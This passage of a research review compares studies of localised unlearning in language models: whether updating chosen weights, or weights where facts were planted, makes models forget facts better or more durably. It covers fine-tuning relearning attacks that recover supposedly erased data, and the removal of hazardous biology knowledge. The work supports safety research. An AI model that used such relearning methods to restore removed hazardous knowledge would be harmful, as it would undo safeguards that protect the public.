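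Two features of this experiment make the result less impressive. First, the right answer for every forgotten athlete is basketball, and no retained athlete plays it. A model that had only learned never to answer "basketball" would do well on both sets without forgetting anything about any player. Second, updating the random components produced hardly any unlearning, even in the original format. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for three of the selections and used the causal tracing rate for the random components. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, random vectors needed six times the learning rate that WAGLE's vectors did, so the random components may have failed here because the steps were too small.

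In a second experiment, which avoids the first problem, Guo and colleagues replaced the sports of 16 or 64 randomly chosen athletes with wrong ones, while the model had to keep the right sport for everyone else. All the selections did about equally well in the original format. On multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup MLPs gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than the other models in the main comparison. On CounterFact, editing the lookup MLPs again worked best on multiple choice, and it also beat editing random MLPs. On paraphrased prompts, it worked best in all but one comparison, where editing random components did better.

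Random MLPs are the most relevant control because they separate the effect of choosing particular MLPs from the effect of training MLPs at all. But the random MLPs could come from any layer, whereas the lookup MLPs for the sports facts were all in early layers. Sampling random MLPs from the same range of layers would show whether the advantage depends on finding the lookup mechanism or only on training early layers.

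### Relearning half of the facts

Guo and colleagues also tested relearning by fine-tuning each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and testing it on the other half. One athlete's sport can't be inferred from another's, so any accuracy regained on the second half probably came from knowledge still in the model. The models edited using causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the lost accuracy, and those with edited lookup MLPs recovered about 20%.

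That contrast compares two methods of selecting components with each other, not with random selection. In the appendix, Guo and colleagues describe random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model as "competitive" with the lookup MLPs. The relearning test therefore shows that causal tracing is a poor way to choose components, but it gives little evidence that the lookup MLPs are a better choice than these alternatives. On CounterFact, no model regained more than 7% accuracy, so the attack was too weak to rank the models.

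The team then probed the edited models and found that, after editing by output tracing, probes on the early layers could still recover the old sport almost perfectly. This is partly inevitable, because changes to later layers cannot alter what earlier ones compute, but it supports Guo and colleagues' explanation that the old fact still enters the stream.

### What this implies for heads

ALMPU's score is a form of output tracing, since it measures how rescaling a head lowers the loss on the model's output. If Guo and colleagues are right, such a score would tend to find heads that carry or extract facts. In one CounterFact experiment, attribution patching selected half the weights in the extraction heads but only 9% of those in the lookup MLPs.

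ALMPU uses its selected heads to imitate an attack rather than to erase knowledge, so this does not make them a bad choice. If fine-tuning restores knowledge by repairing the extraction route, those heads could be good places to imitate the attack.

Guo and colleagues found heads after layer 2 that affected how the model represents an athlete's sport, but left them out of the lookup set because the heads might also do other things. Their work therefore doesn't rule out a role for heads in looking facts up. The lookup set was also large, with more than a billion weights for 16 CounterFact facts.

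### Where the results really conflict

Lee and colleagues found no advantage in three automatic scores. Guo and colleagues similarly found that output tracing, another automatic score, often did no better than training the whole model. The two groups differ only over whether a more careful, manual analysis can find better weights, and Lee and colleagues did not test such an analysis.

The format of the tests could explain much of the remaining difference. Lee and colleagues measured extraction strength, which is how much of an answer the model could still complete after the original question. Guo and colleagues also saw little difference between most selections in that kind of test. The advantage of the lookup MLPs appeared when Guo and colleagues changed the format of the questions, and extraction strength does not measure the effect of such changes.

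Training settings also affect the comparison. Lee and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each selection, while Guo and colleagues reused rates for their random sets. The NPO loss that Lee and colleagues write out has no retain term, whereas Anjarlekar and Pombra weighted the retain and forget losses equally. A retain loss could make it more useful to select weights that separate the knowledge to forget from the knowledge to keep, or it could protect performance on the retain set well enough that the selection no longer matters.

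The best weights to update may also depend on the unlearning method as well as on where the knowledge is stored. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) selected equally large sets of weights for NPO and its variant SimNPO on data derived from TOFU, and the two sets had only a quarter of their weights in common (a Jaccard index of 0.143). If the scores mainly reflected where the facts were stored, two such similar methods should have led to mostly the same weights. Selection by the paper's own score beat ten other ways of choosing weights in 19 of 20 comparisons, but several margins were close to zero.

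ALMPU's selected heads gained most of their lead over small random sets after fine-tuning on the forget set. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Anjarlekar and Pombra report such a relearning test, so their results do not rule out that selection makes unlearning harder to reverse. Guo and colleagues did run one, and their random sets resisted relearning nearly as well as the best selection.

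## Experiments in which the location of the knowledge is known in advance

When unlearning works no better on weights chosen by a score than on random ones, the score may have missed the knowledge, or knowing where the knowledge is may not help unlearning. Experiments on an ordinary model can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows where its knowledge is. Comparing the score with another score would show only whether the two agree.

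Researchers can plant knowledge in a known location by teaching a model new facts while letting only certain weights change. They then know the location before they calculate any score, and can restrict unlearning to those weights, which is called oracle localisation. If this works no better than unlearning in randomly chosen weights, a better score would not help either, at least for planted facts.

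Boglioni and colleagues credit Chang and colleagues (2024) with an early version of this kind of experiment, in which a model learned to recite certain sequences while only a chosen share of the neurons in each layer could change. Chang and colleagues used it to test localisation methods, but not unlearning. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) reports that they also tested those methods without planting sequences in chosen neurons, and found that removing the neurons a method picked often disturbed other memorised sequences too.

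### Unlearning at the planted site or elsewhere

After finding that three existing methods did no better than random selection, Lee and colleagues tested whether perfect localisation would. They again used TOFU's invented authors and the value vectors of the MLPs:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set, with all weights free to change. The result is the ideal that unlearning should reach, a model that has never seen the forget set.
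2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only these on the forget set.
3. They unlearned the forget set by training either the same vectors (the oracle) or an equal number of random vectors from outside that set.

The table gives averages over five random seeds, and higher values are better. WGA is gradient ascent with more weight on words the model is confident about, and DPO here trains the model to answer that it doesn't know. AUES measures the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention, while MU95 measures forgetting at the point where the model has lost 5% of its general usefulness.

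| Model | Objective | AUES, random | AUES, oracle | p | MU95, random | MU95, oracle | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.61 | −10.33 | −10.00 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.71 | −9.45 | −8.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.66 | −13.26 | −13.60 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.37 | −13.75 | −13.64 | 0.39 |
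| OLMo2-7B | WGA | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.64 | −13.88 | −13.77 | 0.56 |
| OLMo2-7B | NPO | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.52 | −14.19 | −14.33 | 0.72 |
| OLMo2-7B | DPO | 0.561 | 0.568 | 0.36 | −13.62 | −13.52 | 0.57 |
| OLMo2-7B | RMU | 0.437 | 0.439 | 0.62 | −12.95 | −13.62 | 0.57 |

The oracle does better than random vectors in nine of the 16 comparisons and worse in seven, and no p-value is below 0.3. High p-values don't prove that the two are equal, so the size of the gaps matters too. Their average AUES never differs by more than 0.007. Judging by the variation between seeds, the experiment could have missed a true difference of 0.02 to 0.04, but probably not a much larger one. MU95 is noisier. With NPO on Llama, the oracle is ahead by 0.89, but the scores vary by 1.4 to 1.9 from seed to seed.

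Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with NPO on about 2,000 synthetic personal records. The AUES was 0.482 for the oracle and 0.473 for random vectors ($p$ = 0.44).

Random vectors earlier needed a much higher learning rate than those chosen by WAGLE, but here Lee and colleagues list a single rate for each model and objective, which evidently suited both regions. The planted vectors therefore seem to have had no special influence on the forget set, even though only they had learned it.

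### How other weights can cancel a planted fact

The structure of an MLP helps explain why the location mattered so little. Its output is the sum of the value vectors $v_i$, weighted by their coefficients $m_i$. Planting changes the vectors in the target region by some amounts $\Delta v_i$. Changing vectors elsewhere by amounts $\Delta' v_j$ undoes the effect if, on the forget texts,

$$\sum_{j \in \text{random}} m_j\, \Delta' v_j \;\approx\; -\sum_{i \in \text{target}} m_i\, \Delta v_i$$

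and if the left side stays near zero on the retain texts. With a tenth of all value vectors free to move, many combinations could satisfy both conditions.

Lee and colleagues tested something close to this on Llama. Instead of training on the model's answers, they trained each layer's MLP output to match that of the ideal model from step 1. The ideal model differs from the planted one mainly in the target vectors, so the choice of which vectors to update should have made a difference if location mattered. But updating random vectors reproduced the ideal outputs about as well as updating the planted ones.

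The two solutions may not be equally durable, however. Updating the planted vectors can reverse the original change, while updating other vectors may leave it in place and add an opposing change. Further training that disturbs the opposing change could then bring the facts back. Lee and colleagues did not test relearning, so their result measures how well a model forgets but not whether the forgetting lasts.

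### Personal data in scattered weights

Boglioni and colleagues included such a test in *LACUNA*. They planted facts in two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, by continuing to pretrain them on a mixture of ordinary text, texts about invented people, and questions and answers about those people.

They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the network's weights, excluding the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers. Training text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change every weight. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set, so the facts to be forgotten were in 15% of the eligible weights and the facts to be kept were in a different 15%.

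With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorised enough personal data to be useful. At 5%, both memorised less than models trained without the restriction, but enough to test unlearning on e-mail addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers.

To measure whether an unlearning method changes the right weights, Boglioni and colleagues give each weight a score $s$, such as the size of its change during unlearning. Precision is the probability that a random weight $i$ inside the forget set's 15% scores higher than a random weight $j$ outside it:

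$$\text{AUC} = P(s_i > s_j)$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the method changed weights indiscriminately. The reported result for each method is its best across several ways of scoring, including whether a change reversed the direction of the planted change.

The experiments compared three existing methods with an oracle. AlphaEdit edits MLP matrices in layers 4 to 8, MemFlex selects modules by their gradients, and SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, can change any weight. The oracle trains only the weights known to hold the forget set, using gradient difference, the objective called Grad-Diff in Anjarlekar and Pombra's tests. The table shows results for e-mail addresses. Recall is the percentage of an answer's tokens that the model still gets right.

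| | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, forget-set recall | 63.2 | 36.8 | 17.7 | 1.6 |
| 1B, retain-set recall | 58.8 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1B, change in MMLU | +0.1 | −1.5 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| 1B, precision | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.515 | 0.915 |
| 7B, forget-set recall | 37.1 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| 7B, retain-set recall | 69.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 7B, change in MMLU | +0.2 | −1.5 | −28.8 | −1.5 |
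| 7B, precision | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.512 | 0.911 |

The oracle's precision is guaranteed to be high because it can change only the planted weights. The precision of AlphaEdit and MemFlex is nearly guaranteed to be low because the planted weights are scattered evenly. Every matrix contains about the same share of them, so a method that selects whole matrices cannot do better than chance. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within the components that these two methods edit and found no improvement.

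On this test, the oracle worked at least as well as any other method for unlearning e-mail addresses, but this was not true for every kind of data. In the 7B model, phone-number recall was 11.0% after unlearning with the oracle and 1.1% after unlearning with SimNPO. But SimNPO badly damaged the model, cutting its MMLU score by 25 to 31 points across the four kinds of data. MemFlex had no precision but matched the oracle on e-mail recall in the 7B model, although it cut the probability of the retained answers to almost nothing.

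### Location or objective?

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that even a simple method can surpass the best existing ones if it targets the right weights. But their oracle differs from the other methods in its objective as well as in which weights it changes. Gradient difference might have done equally well on a random 15% of the weights, or on all of them. Neither run appears in the main experiments or the appendices, so we can't tell from the results how much of the oracle's success came from knowing the location.

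*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) studies how a classifier forgets a class. It keeps the objective fixed and compares weights chosen by a score with a random set of the same size and with all the weights. Any difference between the scored and random sets must therefore come from the choice of weights. Lee and colleagues' experiment supports the same kind of inference, because the oracle and the random vectors share an objective.

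The task in *LACUNA* is also easier than ordinary unlearning because the retained facts are in different weights from the forgotten ones, so the oracle can't overwrite them directly. In Lee and colleagues' models, every weight had been trained on the retain set, including the vectors later trained on the forget set, so the oracle could overwrite retained facts. This may be one reason the oracle did better in *LACUNA*.

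The forget and retain sets also always contain different kinds of data, such as e-mail addresses in one and licence numbers in the other. Boglioni and colleagues chose this arrangement because some methods performed poorly when both sets contained the same kind. But it means a model could score well by producing no e-mail addresses at all, even if it still stored them. Guo and colleagues' basketball experiment had a similar weakness.

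### Whether precise unlearning lasts longer

Boglioni and colleagues tested whether forgotten data would return by fine-tuning the unlearned models on personal data from people outside both sets. They then asked about each of the 100 people in the forget set 200 times and counted the people whose data the model revealed at least once.

For e-mail addresses, MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked a large share of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and the oracle leaked least. Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that precision is associated with real erasure. They report the leak rates only in graphs.

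The other kinds of data weaken this conclusion, because methods could resist the attack without high precision. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted it as well as the oracle did, although SimNPO's precision was about 0.51 and the oracle's about 0.91. In at least one comparison on licence numbers, the two leaked data about exactly the same people, which suggests that some facts are hard to erase by any method. With MemFlex, whose precision was 0.500, the 7B model leaked no phone numbers.

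SimNPO's resistance in the 7B model may partly reflect the damage to the model's general ability. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), which proposes a way to predict resistance to relearning from the weights alone, does not count a model as robust if it is no longer useful. Its prediction uses the same idea as *LACUNA*, that an update should last longer if it is concentrated on weights critical to the forget set and avoids those critical to the retain set.

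The attack was also mild. It followed the procedure that Boglioni and colleagues had used to teach the models to answer questions. That procedure trains only small additions to the last two layers, which contain none of the planted weights, so the attack could reveal facts that had survived elsewhere in the model but could not rebuild them in the weights that the oracle had changed. Fine-tuning the whole model would be a harder test of the oracle and the methods compared with it.

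### Where a fact is stored and where to remove it

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues separated the question of where a model stores a fact from the question of which weights to train to remove it, which localised unlearning usually treats as one. They planted 36 synthetic facts in Qwen2.5-7B through one of two routes, apparently the model's own weights and an added LoRA adapter. They then unlearned every fact with NPO through each route, training about 6 million parameters either way.

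The storage score identified the route that had stored a fact almost perfectly, with an AUROC (the same measure as *LACUNA*'s precision) of 0.981. But that route was better for removing the fact in only 17 of the 36 cases. Training the adapter gave the better result in 35.

The 17 matches between where a fact was stored and which route worked best follow almost automatically from the adapter's 35 wins, although 17 of 36 looks like chance. The reported AUROC equals 318/324, which fits 18 facts planted by each route, since these form $18 \times 18 = 324$ pairs. If the split is even and the adapter wins in all cases but one, the number of matches can only be 17 or 19. A count of 17 means that the exception was a fact planted in the adapter, so the adapter was better for all 18 facts planted in the model's own weights.

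In this example, the known storage site was not the best place to intervene. But the experiment compares two kinds of trainable weights, not two places within a network, and the adapter may be easier to train. The adapter's advantage had a weak negative correlation with the storage score ($r$ = −0.23), which could easily arise by chance with 36 facts.

### Scoring weights by the predicted effect of an update

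Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by what the unlearning update would do to them. Let $u$ be the direction of the update, so that a small step changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta u$. If only group $g$ may move, the loss on a set of texts $q$ rises at the rate

$$e_{g,q} = -\langle P_g \nabla \ell_q,\; P_g u \rangle$$

where $P_g$ keeps only that group's weights and $\nabla \ell_q$ is the gradient of the loss on those texts. They calculate this effect for the forget set, the retain set, other behaviour worth protecting and neutral texts, and combine the results into an Intervention Score:

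$$\text{score} = \frac{f - d}{|n| + \epsilon}$$

Here $f$ is the effect on the forget set and $n$ is the effect on neutral texts. The damage $d$ is the larger of the effects on the retain set and on the protected behaviour, or zero if neither would get worse.

A group scores high if updating it is predicted to cause much forgetting, little damage and little general disturbance. Suppose group A has a predicted forgetting effect of 0.6 and a largest damage of 0.2, while group B has 0.9 and 0.7. If both have a neutral effect of 0.1, A scores about 4 and B about 2, even though updating B is predicted to cause more forgetting.

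ALMPU's score uses only the forget set, so it would favour B, and it is not based on the unlearning update. Intervention Score is also limited because it estimates the effect of one small step, while unlearning takes hundreds of steps, during which the best groups may change.

The score also depends on the objective, which is why the selections for NPO and SimNPO shared only about a quarter of their weights. This overlap is still far above chance. The groups were value vectors, and the budget of 6 million weights covers about 0.3% of the value-vector weights in Llama 3 8B, so two random selections would share about 0.3% of their weights.

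### Rankings that change with the data

On TOFU, Intervention Score beat random selection by only about 0.003 with NPO and 0.002 with SimNPO, on a score of forgetting minus damage. Qian and colleagues also tested other methods on TOFU and on *LACUNA*'s 7B model. The table shows how far ahead of random selection five of them were. The two benchmarks use different scales, so only the signs are comparable. Projected Causal draws on causal analysis, including the work of Guo and colleagues, and GRAIL is a gradient-based method.

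| Method | TOFU, NPO | TOFU, SimNPO | LACUNA, NPO | LACUNA, SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAGLE | −0.132 | −0.291 | +1.15 | +0.44 |
| MemFlex | −0.090 | −0.203 | +1.27 | +0.71 |
| Activation | −0.036 | −0.148 | +1.07 | +0.55 |
| Projected Causal | −0.106 | −0.125 | +1.43 | +0.30 |
| GRAIL | +0.003 | +0.006 | +0.51 | +0.55 |

The TOFU columns mostly favour random selection, as did Lee and colleagues' comparison of existing methods. But on *LACUNA*, random selection ranks last or next to last among the ten methods tested.

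Better localisation is unlikely to explain the reversal. The planted weights in *LACUNA* are spread so evenly that they make up 13% to 17% of nearly every value vector outside the last two layers. No selection of vectors could contain many more planted weights than a random one, although the planted changes may have been larger in some vectors than in others.

A more likely explanation is that high-scoring vectors have more influence on the model's output. Qian and colleagues gave every selection the same objective and number of steps and measured the result once, at the end. Updating influential vectors would then cause both more forgetting and more damage than updating random ones, and either effect could be larger, depending on the data. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the whole trade-off between forgetting and damage and adjusting the learning rate for each selection.

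Gradient difference, the objective of *LACUNA*'s oracle, gave the most mixed results. For these tests, Qian and colleagues used a version of their method that re-evaluates its selection after 160 of 200 steps and can swap up to a tenth of the groups. This version averaged 102.6 over the four kinds of personal data, behind five simpler methods. The best of those, Projected Causal, averaged 109.7. The table shows the method's lead over three others, averaged over three seeds.

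| Compared with | Birth city | Licence number | E-mail address | Phone number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Causal | −28.5 | −0.7 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| MemFlex | −15.1 | +7.7 | +5.9 | −0.4 |
| WAGLE | −9.0 | +8.3 | +6.8 | +0.6 |

Birth cities account for most of the deficit. Without them, the method and Projected Causal scored almost the same. When Qian and colleagues repeated that comparison with new seeds, Projected Causal moved ahead by 0.9 points, and the gap in individual runs ranged from about −10 to +17. They concluded that the ranking was not stable.

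Reconsidering the selection raised the average by only 0.16 points over the original selection and left half the runs unchanged. It could not lower a score, because the method compared the finished results of each candidate, including the original selection, and kept the best.

### How far the three studies agree

Lee et al. and Qian et al. both found that updating weights that did not store a planted fact can make a model forget it at least as well as updating the weights that did. *LACUNA* shows that training the weights where the knowledge was planted works well, but this does not contradict the other two results because it never tests the same training on other weights.

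It remains unclear whether forgetting lasts longer when unlearning changes the planted weights. Only *LACUNA* tested this, using a mild attack and different objectives, and its results differed between e-mail addresses and numbers. The cancellation argument gives a reason to expect some benefit, because an opposing change elsewhere leaves the planted change in place.

Combining the designs would directly test whether location affects the durability of unlearning. Lee and colleagues' oracle and random models start from the same planted facts and undergo the same training, so a relearning attack on both would isolate the effect of location. Boglioni and colleagues could do the same by running their oracle's objective on a random 15% of the weights. A clear difference in leaks would show that location affects durability even where it does not affect the initial forgetting.

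### From planted facts to hazardous knowledge

Planted facts differ from hazardous biology in ways that could change these results. Most planted facts are arbitrary and unrelated to one another, like phone numbers, whereas knowledge about viruses builds on general biology, which the model has to keep. The model also learned about viruses during pretraining, when every weight could change. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to models trained this way.

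The planted locations in Lee and colleagues' study and in *LACUNA* were all random. If ordinary training puts knowledge in places suited to storing it, such as the MLPs that Guo and colleagues identified, changing the weights there might have advantages over changing randomly chosen weights. The experiments show that knowing a location does not always help, but they do not establish that this is equally true of locations that arise in ordinary training.

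The location of knowledge can matter greatly when the whole training process enforces it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved some attention heads and MLP units in every layer for one subject. Texts on that subject could update only the reserved parts, and the model learned other material with those parts switched off. Deleting the reserved parts after training removed the model's knowledge of the subject and left most other knowledge intact.

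Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the original performance, compared with 13 million after RMU. A model trained without articles on biology or related subjects also needed 92 million, so deleting the reserved parts was about as durable as never teaching the subject. However, they had trained the rest of the model to work without those parts. Nobody trained Zephyr-7B that way, so the result doesn't suggest that its biology knowledge is in a few heads.

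None of the three planting studies tests whole heads. Lee and colleagues planted facts only in MLPs, and Qian and colleagues compared two training routes. In *LACUNA*, every head outside the last two layers contains about the same share of planted weights, so even a perfect method of choosing heads would have a precision near 0.5.

In a preliminary experiment, Boglioni and colleagues assigned each group of people a random set of complete attention heads and MLP neurons instead of scattered weights, and the models memorised the data about equally well. They preferred scattered weights because these require no assumptions about a model's architecture, and they report no unlearning results for complete heads and neurons. If facts were planted only in known heads, researchers could check whether ALMPU's score finds those heads, and whether perturbing them protects against relearning better than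 perturbing the same number of other heads.
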